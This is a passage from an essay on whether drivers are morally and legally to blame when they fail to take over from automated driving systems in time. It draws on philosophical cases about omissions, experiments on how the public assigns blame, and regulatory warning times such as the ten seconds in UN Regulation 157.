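Nobody can rerun a crash with a cyclist added, so the evidence has to be indirect. If a camera shows that a driver never looked in the mirror, a cyclist visible only there could not have changed what the driver did. Experiments can vary the hazard for many drivers. In a study by Azimi and colleagues, drivers took over differently for a pedestrian than for a crash scene, which suggests that drivers' responses depend on what is in front of them. However, a group result like this cannot show that any one driver's response depended on the hazard.

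### Failing to respond and being unable to

A person who ignored a reason may still have been able to respond to it. Schlosser suggests looking at what the person does when the same kind of reason is easier to notice. In Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience, 26 of 40 people followed orders to give what they believed was the most severe electric shock. But when people had to inflict the pain directly and could see the suffering, most refused. Schlosser takes this as evidence that those who obeyed could have responded to the victim's pain.

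The same reasoning suggests that a driver who did not brake for a stopped lorry could have responded to it if the driver would have braked had its hazard lights been flashing. But when only seconds are available, flashing lights also change how quickly the driver notices the danger. They might let the driver recognise it a second sooner, which is nearly the same as giving the driver an extra second. The comparison is therefore fair to a driver who watched the lorry for 5 seconds, but it is much weaker evidence about one who had 2 seconds and needed most of that time to see that the lorry was not moving.

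A takeover request is even less suitable for the comparison, because it adds a new reason instead of making the old one more conspicuous.

### Sripada's fallibility paradox

The test of varying the reasons applies to one response at a time. In *The Fallibility Paradox*, Sripada (2019) raises a problem about people who pass such tests repeatedly and then make a mistake.

His example is Fei, who does 1,000 trials of a task based on the Stroop test, where people see the name of a colour printed in a different colour and have to respond to one while ignoring the other. Fei is deeply committed to doing her best and tries equally hard on every trial. A correct response also serves her concern for animals, and an error goes against it. She gets 996 trials right and four wrong.

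Fei is much better than most people, who make errors on about 5 to 10 per cent of the trials in which the word and the ink disagree. Rewards for accuracy reduce the error rate, but virtually nobody gets through a long session without a mistake, and very high stakes can make people perform worse. The argument then runs as follows:

1. The same mechanism produces all 1,000 of Fei's responses.
2. This mechanism is responsive to reasons on every trial, because it is outstandingly reliable.
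3. If the other conditions for responsibility are met, people are responsible for what such a mechanism produces.
4. Fei is therefore responsible for her four errors.
5. But she is powerless to prevent rare errors, so it seems wrong to hold her responsible for them.

Part of the puzzle comes from the difference between one trial and many. If Fei has a 99.6 per cent chance of success on each trial and the trials are independent, her chance of getting all 1,000 right is 0.996<sup>1000</sup>, or about 1.8 per cent. She is therefore very likely to fail at least once, even though she is very unlikely to fail on any given trial. This resembles the lottery paradox of Henry Kyburg, whom Sripada cites. It seems reasonable to believe that any given ticket will lose, but not that all of them will.

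The errors are inevitable because the brain is noisy. Sripada refers to a model in which evidence for each answer builds up over time until it reaches a boundary, much as in the braking model by Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues. Attention pushes the process towards the right answer, but random noise occasionally carries it to the wrong one. In the simplest version of the model, with two equally distant boundaries, the probability of an error is:

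*P* = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>2*av*/*s*²</sup>)

Here *v* is the strength of the push towards the right answer, *a* is the amount of evidence the person waits for, and *s* is the amount of noise. The error rate is 0.4 per cent when 2*av*/*s*² is about 5.5. If the person waits for twice as much evidence, the error rate falls to about 1 in 62,000, but the average decision takes about twice as long. Waiting for more evidence reduces errors but never eliminates them, and it takes time that a driver may not have. The Stroop task needs a more complicated version of the model, but the same basic pattern holds.

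### A rare failed takeover

Suppose a committed driver faces one takeover every working day and handles 99.6 per cent of them correctly. Over 250 working days, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.996<sup>250</sup>, or 63 per cent. The figures are invented, but even the well-prepared drivers in the steering experiment by Mole and colleagues occasionally left the road.

If the driver's one failure injures somebody, moderate reasons-responsiveness implies that the driver had guidance control, because the same mechanism worked on all the other days. But it seems harsh to blame the driver for a slip that even the most careful person will eventually make. It wouldn't help to say that the driver could have succeeded on that occasion. Storrs-Fox defends the view that someone can have an ability on a particular occasion and still fail. J. L. Austin gave the example of a golfer who misses a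 short putt that he could have holed in exactly those conditions. Some philosophers reply that the golfer had only a general ability to hole such putts.

Storrs-Fox applies this to Krishani, a driver who does not know that somebody has put a reaction-slowing drug in her coffee. In one version, the drug makes her unable to avoid a pedestrian. In another, she can still avoid the pedestrian, but the drug makes her ability slightly less reliable, and she fails. Storrs-Fox argues that she is not responsible in either version, because something impelled her to act as she did. If that is right, showing that a driver was able to brake in time is not enough to justify blame.

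The paradox protects fewer drivers from blame than it might seem to. The crashes in the Swedish tests were too frequent, and too closely linked to drivers' trust in the automation, to be due to chance. The San Antonio driver cannot rely on the paradox either, because he was distracted, whereas Fei was trying her hardest.

### Replies open to the theory

A defender of reasons-responsiveness could say that a different mechanism produced the four errors. Sripada finds this implausible, since the trials were alike and Fei tried equally hard in all of them. One might distinguish the mechanisms by saying that only the correct responses expressed her goals and values. But then those goals and values would determine whether she was responsible, and responsiveness would add little to the explanation.

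Raising the standard does not help either. David Brink and Dana Nelkin require people to react to reasons more regularly than Fischer and Ravizza do, but Fei would meet any standard short of perfection, which nobody would meet. Sripada also argues that it makes little difference whether the theory applies to the mechanism or to the whole person. Treating responsibility as a matter of degree seems to make things worse. By Coates and Swenson's measure, Fei would be highly responsible for each error, because she came as close as anyone can to responding correctly and only a little noise in her brain kept her from the right answer.

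Sripada prefers a valuationist theory, on which people are responsible for actions that express what they care about. Fei's errors don't express what she cares about, so on this theory she is not responsible for them. Carelessness is a difficulty for the theory, because many people would blame a driver who forgets to check a mirror, even though the driver may care a great deal about cyclists. Samuel Murray and colleagues argue that people are responsible for some slips like this, and Sripada accepts that a complete defence of the valuationist view would have to answer their argument.

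The most promising reply treats the slip as an excuse. On the version of reasons-responsiveness that Setman sets out, people are to blame only if they were able to respond to the reasons, failed to, and had no excuse. His example is Mariem, a driver who does not give way to pedestrians. She may be to blame if she couldn't be bothered, but not if the cause was a heart attack or a chance misfiring in her brain, even though she normally responds to pedestrians well. A defender can therefore agree that Fei was responsive on all 1,000 trials and still excuse the four errors.

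This reply needs a way to tell a chance slip from a culpable one, since laziness has causes too. The philosophers Victoria McGeer and Philip Pettit call this the hard problem of responsibility. If Mariem failed because she was weak-willed, one can ask why she never overcame that weakness, and then why she failed at that, until the explanation reaches something she could not help. Setman follows their solution, which justifies blame partly by its future effects, because being held to account helps people become more responsive to reasons. Blame may teach a driver to look up more often, but it can't remove the noise that made Fei slip. The weakness of this solution is that blaming someone unfairly might also make drivers more careful.

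In practice, the driver's behaviour before the slip is better evidence than the slip itself. Suppose two drivers brake half a second too late for a stopped lorry. One had been watching the road and has a long record of prompt takeovers, so Fei's excuse may well apply. The other had not looked up for 10 seconds. Noise may have added the last half-second to that driver's response too, but they would have had time to spare if they had been watching.

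## Does too little time excuse the failure?

If nobody could have prevented a collision in the time available, the driver is not to blame for failing to prevent it, but may be to blame for not trying or for looking away beforehand. The public seems less forgiving. In one experiment, people recognised that distracted drivers were less able to respond but did not blame them any less.

A driver who fails to take over usually does harm by an omission, such as not braking or not steering. In *Responsibility, Control, and Omissions*, Fischer (1997) uses "omission" so broadly that everyone counts as omitting to stop the Earth's rotation. In this sense, calling a failed takeover an omission does not show that the driver could have avoided it.

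### The sharks and the drowning child

The best-known case about responsibility for omissions comes from Fischer and Ravizza's *Responsibility for Omissions*, a chapter of their 1998 book. John is walking by the sea when he notices a child struggling in the water. He thinks the child will drown without his help, but he can't be bothered to help, and the child drowns. John didn't know that there were sharks in the water that would have eaten him before he reached the child. He may be to blame for deciding not to help and for not trying, but he is not to blame for failing to save the child.

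Fischer's 1997 article includes a version of the case without sharks that is closer to a failed takeover. The child was already about to drown when John saw it, and went under one second after he decided not to jump in. Fischer reaches the same verdict as in the version with sharks, so a lack of time can excuse a failure as fully as a physical obstacle can.

Fischer holds that responsibility never requires the ability to do otherwise, so he cannot excuse John on the ground that he could not have saved the child. Instead, he explains the excuse with a two-stage test. First, John's failure to move must come from his own reasons-responsive mechanism, and it does, since he would have jumped in for a good enough reason. Second, the outcome must be sensitive to what he does with his body. John fails this stage because the child would have drowned even if he had swum out.

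### A driver in John's position

Suppose a car is travelling at 100 km/h with traffic on both sides when a stopped lorry comes into view 56 metres ahead, 2 seconds away. Neither the automation nor the driver reacts. The car needs 64 metres to stop under firm braking, so even braking instantly would not prevent a collision. Like John, the driver fails the second stage of Fischer's test and is not to blame for the collision.

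It is harder to say whether the driver is to blame for not trying, because John made a decision and the driver may not have. If the driver needed the full 2 seconds to see the lorry and realise that it was standing still, there was no time left to respond to that reason, so the driver fails the first stage too. "The driver didn't even brake" is a fair accusation only if the driver had time to understand why braking was necessary. John also knew that nobody else was going to help, whereas a driver may believe that the car is about to brake.

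Another difference that counts against the driver is that braking too late to prevent a collision still slows the car, whereas swimming halfway to a drowning child achieves nothing. A driver who brakes after 1 second hits the lorry at about 75 km/h instead of 100. If somebody dies who would have survived the slower impact, the driver had some control over the death, though none over whether there was a collision. An excuse for the crash therefore doesn't automatically excuse the injuries.

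### What the critics dispute

Harry Frankfurt agrees that John is not responsible for the death but denies that John's inability to save the child is the reason. He imagines a version without sharks in which, if John had started to consider a rescue, an irresistible desire to do something else would have driven the thought from his mind. John never considers it. He could not have saved the child in this version either, yet Frankfurt holds him responsible because he stayed on the beach out of indifference.

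Alison McIntyre makes a similar point with a forest ranger who decides not to start a backfire, a controlled burn that would stop an approaching forest fire. In one version, the ranger's fuel has leaked away and the matches are wet. In the other, the equipment works, but a neurologist is monitoring the ranger's thoughts and would have prevented the ranger from deciding to start the backfire. The ranger could not have stopped the fire in either version, but seems responsible only in the second, where an attempt would have succeeded.

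A shortage of time is like the wet matches in that the driver would have failed even if they had tried. But the neurologist never intervenes and so has no effect on what the ranger does, whereas a shortage of time is often the reason the driver has not yet decided anything.

Clarke (2011), in *Omissions, Responsibility, and Symmetry*, proposes a simpler test than Fischer and Ravizza's: people are responsible for not doing something only if they would have been able to do it had they intended to. This gives the right answer for John and for both forest rangers. For drivers, the result depends on when the imagined intention begins. Suppose a driver has 3 seconds before impact, and needs 1.5 seconds to recognise that a lorry is stationary and another 0.5 seconds to reach the brake. Nobody can intend to brake for a danger they have not yet recognised, so the test is fair only if the intention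 begins at the earliest moment this driver could have formed it. That leaves 1 second for braking, which makes a collision unavoidable. If the intention instead began at the first instant, the driver would have 2.5 seconds for braking, just enough to stop.

Clarke also disputes what Fischer and Ravizza hold fixed when they imagine John trying to save the child. In one of their cases, the sharks are in a pen, and a villain would have released them if John had jumped in. Fischer and Ravizza imagine the gate staying shut, because nobody actually opened it, and conclude that John is responsible for not saving the child. Clarke replies that the sharks would still have eaten John. Clarke then gives a case in which the sharks are loose, but a marine biologist would have lured them away if John had tried. Holding fixed that the biologist did nothing would excuse John, even though his attempt would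 have succeeded.

Cars can raise the same problem. Suppose a car applies full braking force as soon as the driver touches the pedal, and only this extra force could have prevented a particular crash. The driver never touches the pedal, so the system never acts. On Clarke's test the driver could have prevented the crash, and this seems right, because the extra force was available. If a fault would have made the car ignore the pedal, the driver could not have prevented the crash. An investigator therefore needs to know how the car would have responded, as well as how quickly the driver could have moved.

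*The Frankfurt Cases and Responsibility for Omissions* sets out a more radical challenge. If John is not responsible when the sharks are loose, he is not responsible when a villain would release them, and therefore not when someone is merely standing by to change his mind. If there is no principled difference between these cases, being unable to act excuses all three omissions. Cova (2017) objects that Swenson's argument, which also relies on the comparison with the sharks, leaves out two basic conditions for responsibility, one concerning performance and the other explanation.

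These disputes make little difference for a driver who runs out of time. Clarke disagrees with Fischer and Ravizza about the penned sharks, but all three, like Frankfurt and McIntyre, excuse a person when something already in place would have made any attempt fail. Loose sharks, wet matches or a shortage of time would each do that.

### Fair opportunity

Writing about excuses in 1961, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart said that the people we punish should have had the normal physical and mental capacities for obeying the law, and "a fair opportunity to exercise these capacities". In *Fairness and the Architecture of Responsibility*, Brink and Nelkin (2013) develop this idea into an account of both moral and criminal responsibility.

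They call the first requirement normative competence, the ability to recognise that something is wrong and to act on that recognition. The second is situational control. Someone who drives a getaway car because a robber has threatened their family may be competent, but the threat takes away a fair chance to refuse. Brink and Nelkin think both requirements express one idea, that blame is fair only if the person had a fair opportunity to avoid doing wrong.

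To be responsible, people need to have these capacities, but they do not need to have used them. Otherwise nobody who knowingly did wrong would be responsible. So a driver who recognises the danger, has time to brake and does not bother has no excuse. But Brink and Nelkin reject Fischer and Ravizza's weak standard for reactivity. They argue that if someone is so afraid of public places that she would leave home only under imminent threat of death, that one reaction is not enough to make her fully responsible for staying in. Likewise, a driver is not fully responsible just because he could have braked in time with some extraordinary prompt.

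A driver with an excuse may still feel terrible. Brink and Nelkin cite Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who, through no fault of his own, kills a child who runs into the road. It is appropriate for him to feel a kind of regret that a bystander would not, because he was driving. Williams distinguishes this regret from guilt. A driver who keeps saying "I should have braked" after a crash that left no time to brake may be expressing that regret, so the words should not be treated as a confession.

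### Is the shortage in the driver or the situation?

Brink and Nelkin sort excuses partly by whether the obstacle is internal to the person, such as immaturity, or external, such as poor lighting that hides somebody in need of help. A shortage of time is hard to classify as either, because whether 3 seconds is too short depends on how long the person needs.

Suppose two drivers each have 3 seconds to start braking. One needs 2 seconds and stops, but the other needs 4 and crashes. The situation was the same for both, so the difference lies in their capacities. With only 1 second each, both would have crashed, and it would be odd to say that anything was wrong with either of them.

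Brink and Nelkin describe a version of their theory that suits such cases better than a two-item checklist. In this version, the two requirements interact, so the capacities people need depend on their situation. Their example is that teenagers may deserve more leniency than adults for wrongs committed in a group, because they are less able to resist the same peer pressure. Likewise, the less time a situation allows, the faster a driver has to react. A practical rule would be to treat the shortage of time as a lack of opportunity if an ordinary attentive driver would also have failed, and as a lack of capacity if such a driver would have succeeded.

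The classification matters because the two excuses have different consequences. A lack of opportunity doesn't count against the driver, but it raises questions about whoever shaped the situation, such as the engineers who chose how early the car would request a takeover. Earlier warnings might prevent the next crash. If the driver lacked capacity, the questions are about the driver. Someone who always needs 4 seconds has an excuse for this crash, but it is reasonable to ask whether that person should supervise the system again. A driver who already knew about the problem may have been wrong to take on the job.

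Distraction is harder to classify. It resembles a lack of capacity because it temporarily slows an otherwise capable driver, but the cause may be the driver's decision to watch a film or an hour with nothing to do while the car drove itself.

In later work, Brink defines situational control as freedom from wrongful interference by other people. This definition works poorly for a shortage of time. Two drivers might each have one second to respond, one because a manufacturer negligently designed a late warning and the other because a bend hid a stopped lorry. By Brink's definition, only the first might have lost situational control. His joint article with Nelkin is more plausible because it allows that natural forces can excuse too. Its example is Aristotle's captain, who has to throw valuable cargo overboard in a storm.

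### Two doubts about the theory

The legal scholar Stephen Morse accepts that people need certain capacities to be responsible, but does not see what "fair opportunity" adds. He compares fair opportunity to a psychiatric diagnosis, which follows automatically once a patient meets the criteria. On this view, calling a driver's opportunity unfair adds nothing once we know what the driver could see, understand and do in the time available.

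This is a good objection to using the phrase as if it were evidence. But the word "fair" is still useful in cases about time, because measurements alone do not determine how much effort or skill to expect. Suppose one driver in twenty could have stopped in time. The crash was not strictly unavoidable, yet most people would hesitate to blame the other nineteen. Saying that they had no fair opportunity is a judgment about what it is reasonable to demand, and that judgment needs its own defence.

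Morse also argues that nobody can reliably distinguish an addict who cannot resist an urge from one who does not. A lack of time is easier to assess. Recorders can show when an obstacle appeared and when the driver moved, and experiments can show how long similar drivers take to respond. It remains uncertain whether any one driver could not respond in time or did not, but the evidence is much better than it is for the strength of a craving.

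Husak (2025) argues in *Is Fair Opportunity a Comprehensive Theory of Responsibility?* that Brink's theory cannot account for the moral relevance of not knowing that one is doing wrong. Suppose two equally capable drivers have the same time to respond, and both are reading when the car fails. One knows that the system requires constant attention, while a misleading demonstration has led the other to believe that reading is allowed. The first driver seems more blameworthy.

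Brink could reply that the second driver had less opportunity to discover the rule. That reply works if the demonstration was convincing, but not if both drivers had the same manual and only one happened to read it. Husak's objection suggests treating fair opportunity as a minimum condition for blame. On that view, a driver who lacked a fair opportunity should not be blamed, but the condition does not determine how much blame is right for a driver who can be blamed.

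### The earlier-fault objection

The strongest objection to excusing drivers who run out of time is that many of them caused the shortage themselves, by looking at a phone, driving too fast or no longer supervising a system they had agreed to supervise. It would be strange if paying less attention gave a driver an excuse.

The law on duress supports the objection. Brink and Nelkin note that the Model Penal Code excuses people who give in to a threat that a person of reasonable firmness could not have resisted, but not if they were responsible for being under threat. Morse argues similarly that even if addicts can think of nothing but the drug when the craving is at its worst, they ought to take precautions in their calmer moments, and can be responsible for harm that follows if they don't.

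The objection is right that such drivers are at fault, but not necessarily for what they did in the last seconds. *Omissions, Moral Luck, and Minding the Epistemic Gap* defends the principle that people cannot be *directly* responsible for failing to do what they were unable to do. Under this principle, they may still be responsible because of their earlier conduct, but that conduct then has to justify the blame.

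The table shows why it helps to judge the two separately. In its hypothetical case, a car is approaching a stopped lorry at 100 km/h. An attentive driver brakes firmly 1.5 seconds after the lorry appears, while a driver looking at a screen takes 4 seconds.

| Time from the lorry appearing to impact | Attentive driver | Driver looking at a screen | What looking away changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 s | Stops in time | Hits the lorry at 37 km/h | Whether there was a collision |
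| 3 s | Hits the lorry at 59 km/h | Hits the lorry at 100 km/h | How severe the collision was |
| 1.5 s | Hits the lorry at 100 km/h | Hits the lorry at 100 km/h | Nothing |

The distracted driver looks at the screen and takes the same risk in every row. In the first row, looking away explains the collision, so it is reasonable to blame the driver for the crash because of that earlier fault. In the last row, an attentive driver would have crashed just as hard, so the distracted driver is not to blame for the death of anyone in the lorry, but is still to blame for looking away, as they would be on an empty road.

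Blame for the earlier conduct should also depend on what the driver could foresee at the time. A driver who glances at a navigation screen and a driver who watches a film for ten minutes can both look up 2 seconds too late. If we judge only the last 2 seconds, they look equally bad or equally excusable, even though the one watching the film took a much greater risk.

Agreeing to supervise is a weaker basis for blame than looking away. A lifeguard who agrees to watch a beach has a duty to watch it, but is not to blame for a drowning that no lifeguard could have reached in time. Similarly, a driver who switches on a Level 2 system takes on a duty to watch the road and respond as well as an attentive person can, but agreeing to do so cannot make the driver faster. Agreeing would be a fault if the driver knew, or should have known, that the task was impossible, but few drivers have had reason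 to measure how quickly they can take over.

The most difficult cases involve drivers whose minds wander. They have not chosen to look away and may not notice that they have stopped paying attention. *Moral Responsibility for Unwitting Omissions* discusses similar failures outside driving, such as leaving a dog in a hot car or forgetting to buy something one promised to get. Most people blame a person who does this, even though that person seems to lack both awareness and control. The article defends such blame by tracing responsibility back to an earlier point. For a supervising driver, that would be a moment when a precaution was possible, such as when deciding to carry on while tired. If there was no such moment, it is hard to say what the driver should have done differently.

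### How the public assigns blame

A 2022 online experiment at Delft University of Technology tested whether people take a driver's reduced ability into account. The researchers recruited 250 licensed drivers and analysed the answers of the 238 who passed the attention checks. Each participant read one of five stories about a driver called Robyn, whose partially automated car had driven well for a long time. The car then required Robyn to take over in a dangerous situation, and Robyn failed to prevent a crash. Robyn was attentive in one story and had been distracted in the other four, for seconds or for minutes, by the car's entertainment system or a wandering mind.

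Participants rated Robyn's awareness of the situation, ability to take control, and responsibility for the crash from 0 to 100. They rated a distracted Robyn about 31 points less aware than an attentive one, and the less aware they thought Robyn was, the less able they thought Robyn was to take control. But they did not assign Robyn significantly less responsibility when they thought Robyn was less able to take control. They held a distracted Robyn about 10 points more responsible than an attentive one, though the estimate is imprecise (99 per cent confidence interval 0.3 to 21.5). They held the car and its manufacturer much less responsible than Robyn, and no more responsible when Robyn was less able to respond.

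Many participants justified their ratings by pointing to an earlier commitment. They said Robyn had chosen to buy or drive the car, should have known what the manual required and was supposed to be supervising. The few who mentioned that people are easily distracted or need time to react held Robyn less responsible.

The researchers describe a "culpability gap" between how much blame drivers receive and how much they could have done. The participants' reasons suggest a more charitable reading, that they blamed Robyn for failing to supervise rather than for failing to perform an impossible takeover. The question allowed this reading because it asked how responsible each party was for the accident without separating moral, legal and causal responsibility. Distraction also made Robyn both less able to take over and more at fault, so the experiment cannot cleanly show how people treat reduced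 ability alone.

However, the charitable reading does not easily explain how participants judged mind-wandering. They held Robyn about as responsible for it as for choosing to use the entertainment system. If they were carefully judging the earlier conduct, we would expect them to be more lenient about an unintended lapse. Experience might change these judgments, since most participants had rarely or never driven a partially automated car.

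A machine also seems to receive less blame when it shares control with a person. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) ran five studies with invented crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. A primary driver controlled the car, and a secondary driver was supposed to correct any mistakes. Either could be a person or a machine. When only one driver made a mistake, participants mostly blamed that driver, human or machine. When the primary driver made a mistake and the secondary driver failed to correct it, participants blamed the human more than the machine. The table shows this difference on a 100-point scale.

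| Study | Participants | Extra blame for the human |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Four combinations of human and machine drivers | 786 | 16.9 points |
| 2. Human and machine sharing control | 382 | 17.5 points |
| 3. A choice between killing one person and killing five | 389 | 3.6 points |
| 4. Crashes presented as newspaper articles | 375 | 10.7 points |
| 5. Newspaper articles, nationally representative US sample | 2,000 | 2.6 points |

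Worse performance alone does not explain why the human got more blame. In the first study, participants gave a machine acting as primary driver 68 points for blame and causal responsibility when another machine was supervising it, but only 57 when a person was, even though the machine made the same mistake in both cases. Awad and colleagues worry that juries with this bias would put too little pressure on manufacturers to improve their cars.

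The size of the bias is less certain than its direction. It was 17 points in the first two studies but less than 3 in the sample that best represents the American public. The bias may therefore be weak, but it is widespread, since 33 of the 40 demographic groups in that sample blamed the human more.

Neither team varied how many seconds the driver had, so these experiments don't show whether people would excuse an attentive driver who ran out of time. A direct test would vary only the length of the warning, for example from half a second to 10 seconds, while keeping the driver's attention and earlier conduct the same. Participants would judge the failure to respond and the driver's earlier conduct separately.

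Even a clear result would not settle what is fair. Brink and Nelkin treat people's tendency to blame as evidence of who is responsible, and evidence can mislead. They find a rival view in P. F. Strawson's work, which holds that no independent standard could show our general patterns of blame to be wrong. Even on that view, people can apply their own standards inconsistently. Someone who normally excuses people for what nobody could have prevented therefore has a reason to excuse the driver too.

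## What warning times do regulators and courts treat as enough?

The clearest official figure comes from United Nations rules, under which an approved Level 3 car normally has to keep driving for at least 10 seconds after a takeover request before it begins to stop on its own. German and British legislation requires enough time but gives no number, and under Level 2 rules the driver is expected to be ready at every moment. No court has set a general minimum. In the best-known crash cases, the driver's inattention mattered more than the time available.

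### Ten seconds in UN Regulation 157

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping systems, which do all the driving on motorway-type roads at up to 130 km/h. The regulation took effect in January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations treaty record. Its term for a takeover request is "transition demand". The table shows what the car must do under the 2023 text if the driver never responds. Further amendments were on the agenda in June 2026, according to the Council of the EU.

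| Time after the request | What the car does |
|---|---|
| 0 s | Gives a visual signal with a sound or vibration, switches off entertainment on its own displays and keeps driving |
| 4 s at the latest | Escalates the warning, which must now include a physical signal such as vibration |
| 10 s at the earliest | Turns on the hazard lights and begins a controlled stop |
| About 19 s, from 130 km/h | Comes to a standstill, if it brakes at 4 m/s² from the tenth second |

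The system must keep driving and avoiding collisions during the 10 seconds, so a driver who takes over after 9 seconds has used the period as intended. The 10 seconds are not a deadline for the driver, whose duties the regulation leaves to national traffic law.

For an event the car knows about in advance, such as a motorway exit, the request must come early enough for the car to stop before reaching it. If the car is travelling at *v* metres per second, waits 10 seconds after the request and then brakes at 4 m/s², the request must come at least 10 + *v*/8 seconds before the car would reach the event at a steady speed. That is 12.1 seconds at 60 km/h and 14.5 seconds at 130 km/h. Braking in such a stop is normally limited to 4 m/s², and gentler braking requires an earlier request.

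No such minimum applies to unplanned events, such as roadworks or a load falling from a lorry. The car must request a takeover as soon as it detects one, however close it is. But the car also has to deal with any immediate danger itself. If a slower vehicle cuts in, for example, the system must avoid a collision whenever the time to collision is longer than:

*v*<sub>rel</sub> / (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

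Here *v*<sub>rel</sub> is the difference in speed in metres per second, and the other vehicle's sideways movement must have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. For a vehicle travelling 36 km/h slower, the limit is about 1.2 seconds. Few people could put down a book and brake in that time, so it makes sense for the car to do the braking.

The regulation also requires the car to keep checking that the driver is available to respond. At least two signs, such as blinking or deliberate head movements, must have confirmed this within the last 30 seconds. Otherwise the car must warn the driver, and if the warning continues for 15 seconds, the car must request a takeover.

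The protection is weakest when an essential system fails, such as the power supply or the brakes. The car may then begin stopping immediately, and it may no longer be able to meet the regulation's other requirements. The driver could have much less than 10 seconds, with little help from the car.

The driver takes back control by deactivating the system, for example by steering or braking with a hand on the wheel. After a takeover request, taking hold of the wheel is enough if the car confirms that the driver is attentive. The car can confirm this when the driver looks mainly at the road, looks at the mirrors or turns their head towards the driving task. Only one of these is needed, so a driver can regain control without having checked a mirror.

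The regulation cites no experiments for the 10 seconds, but research on takeovers partly supports the figure. After 10 seconds, most of the distracted drivers in the study by Kuehn and colleagues had switched off the automation, though some had not yet checked a mirror and the speedometer. Ten seconds is therefore enough for most people to start driving, but some will still know little about the traffic around them.

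### The regulation's model of a careful driver

Regulation 157 also contains a model of how fast a "competent and careful human driver" reacts. If the simulated driver could have prevented a collision, the car should prevent it too. The drafters expected the automation to avoid some collisions that the simulated driver could not.

One of the regulation's two simulated drivers can only brake. This driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise a risk and another 0.75 seconds to begin braking, so braking starts 1.15 seconds after the first sign of danger. The brakes take a further 0.6 seconds to reach full force, a deceleration of 7.6 m/s². From 100 km/h, the driver needs about 91 metres to stop, so a stationary lorry has to come into view at least 3.3 seconds ahead. From 70 km/h, the driver needs at least 2.7 seconds.

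That second figure is slightly less than the roughly 3 seconds for which the obstacle was fully in view in the Swedish test-track experiments. The simulated driver would therefore have stopped in time, yet more than a quarter of the real drivers hit the obstacle. The simulation doesn't include a driver's trust that the car will brake, or the time spent waiting to see whether it does. The model may be a good standard for a machine, but it would be a harsh one for a person who has supervised that machine for half an hour.

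### German law and the Ethics Commission

The German Road Traffic Act has covered Level 3 driving since a 2017 amendment. It allows drivers to turn their attention away from the traffic and the controls, as long as they remain alert enough to respond. The system must be able to give drivers sufficient warning before they have to take over, but the Act does not specify how many seconds are sufficient.

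German Level 3 drivers must resume control without undue delay when the system asks them to. They must also do so when they notice, or obvious circumstances should make them notice, that the conditions for using the system no longer hold. For example, a driver who feels a tyre burst cannot keep reading, even if the system has given no warning. This second duty makes drivers partly responsible for failures that occur without a warning, but only for obvious ones.

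The Act requires drivers to take back control *unverzüglich*, which in German civil law means without culpable delay. This makes the rule flexible, but it cannot settle whether a driver was to blame, because a court must decide which delays are excusable before it can say whether the driver broke the rule.

The 2017 amendment mainly preserved the existing system of liability and insurance, according to *Reasonable, Adequate and Efficient Allocation of Liability Costs for Automated Vehicles* (2018). The car's keeper is strictly liable, while the driver can avoid liability by proving they were not at fault. A driver who had too little time therefore has a defence, and the victim can still recover damages from the keeper. The Act also requires the car to record takeover requests and changes of control, so a court can usually establish when the request came.

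In 2017, an ethics commission appointed by the German transport ministry took a stricter view of sudden handovers. It said manufacturers should design highly automated cars so that they practically never need to hand control abruptly to the driver in an emergency. It also said that the technology should adapt to how people communicate and respond, rather than the reverse, and that in an emergency the car should reach a safe condition without human help. Koopman and Widen, who write on the safety and law of automated vehicles, describe the commission's report as early and influential.

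The commission did not propose a minimum number of seconds. In its view, a car that hands control to its driver 2 seconds before a collision has a design fault, however quickly the driver reacts. Regulation 157 largely follows the same principle. It requires the car to keep driving and then stop itself, unless a severe failure makes that impossible.

### Immunity during the transition period in Britain

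The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 differs from German law by creating the role of user-in-charge, a person in the driving position of a car that is driving itself. The user-in-charge is immune from prosecution for offences that arise from how the car drives, such as speeding or careless driving, but keeps other duties, including having insurance and staying fit to drive.

A takeover request starts a transition period, and the immunity lasts until the user takes control or the period ends. The Act doesn't give a number of seconds, so regulators set the period when they authorise a particular vehicle. It must be long enough for the user to prepare and take control. The car must keep driving safely and legally during the period and must deal safely with a user who does not respond. In June 2025 the government said it planned to have the full scheme in force in the second half of 2027.

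The Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*, an official British page, says that lane keeping systems are approved to UN Regulation 157. Cars with these systems would therefore give drivers at least 10 seconds' warning, the UN minimum. There is still little evidence for any longer period. In the Department for Transport's study, some drivers took over while a film was still playing.

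A fixed period gives users certainty but creates a sharp boundary. With a period of 10 seconds, a user would have immunity for a collision after 9.9 seconds but could face prosecution for one after 10.1. Losing immunity does not make the user guilty, though. For a charge of careless driving, prosecutors would still have to prove that the person drove worse than a competent and careful driver would have.

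### Level 2 drivers get no grace period

None of these periods protects a Level 2 driver. Under United Nations Regulation 171, which covers driver control assistance systems, the driver remains responsible because these systems do not completely take over the driving task. Responsibility never transfers, so there is no moment from which to measure a minimum warning time.

Suppose a Level 3 car and a Level 2 car each approach a stopped lorry that comes into view 4 seconds ahead, and neither car brakes. The Level 3 driver has been watching a film, and the Level 2 driver has been watching the road for an hour. Oddly, the rules protect the Level 3 driver more. That is defensible as a division of work, because the Level 3 car was supposed to handle the lorry and the Level 2 car was not. But a driver who is ready to act at once may still be unable to do so. In the experiment by Mole and colleagues,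 even attentive drivers took several seconds to respond to subtle steering failures. A rule that puts the driver in charge at all times does not establish whether that driver could have prevented a particular crash.

### New rules in 2026

In June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle rules approved the first global regulations for automated driving systems, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported. The regulations consist of two parallel texts because countries belong to different treaties. One is a global technical regulation, which countries have to write into their own law. The other is UN Regulation 185, which lets countries recognise each other's vehicle approvals.

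Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the parties to the treaty of it on 30 July, and it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object by the end of January 2027.

The new rules depend less on strict tests with pass marks and more on safety cases, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*. A safety case is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for its intended use. Manufacturers could then justify a warning time for their own system and customers, which is sensible because takeover times vary widely. Relying on safety cases also makes the quality of manufacturers' evidence more important.

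The new rules also require a system that relies on a person to check that the person is ready before transferring control, according to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT. If nobody responds, the car must bring itself to a safe state.

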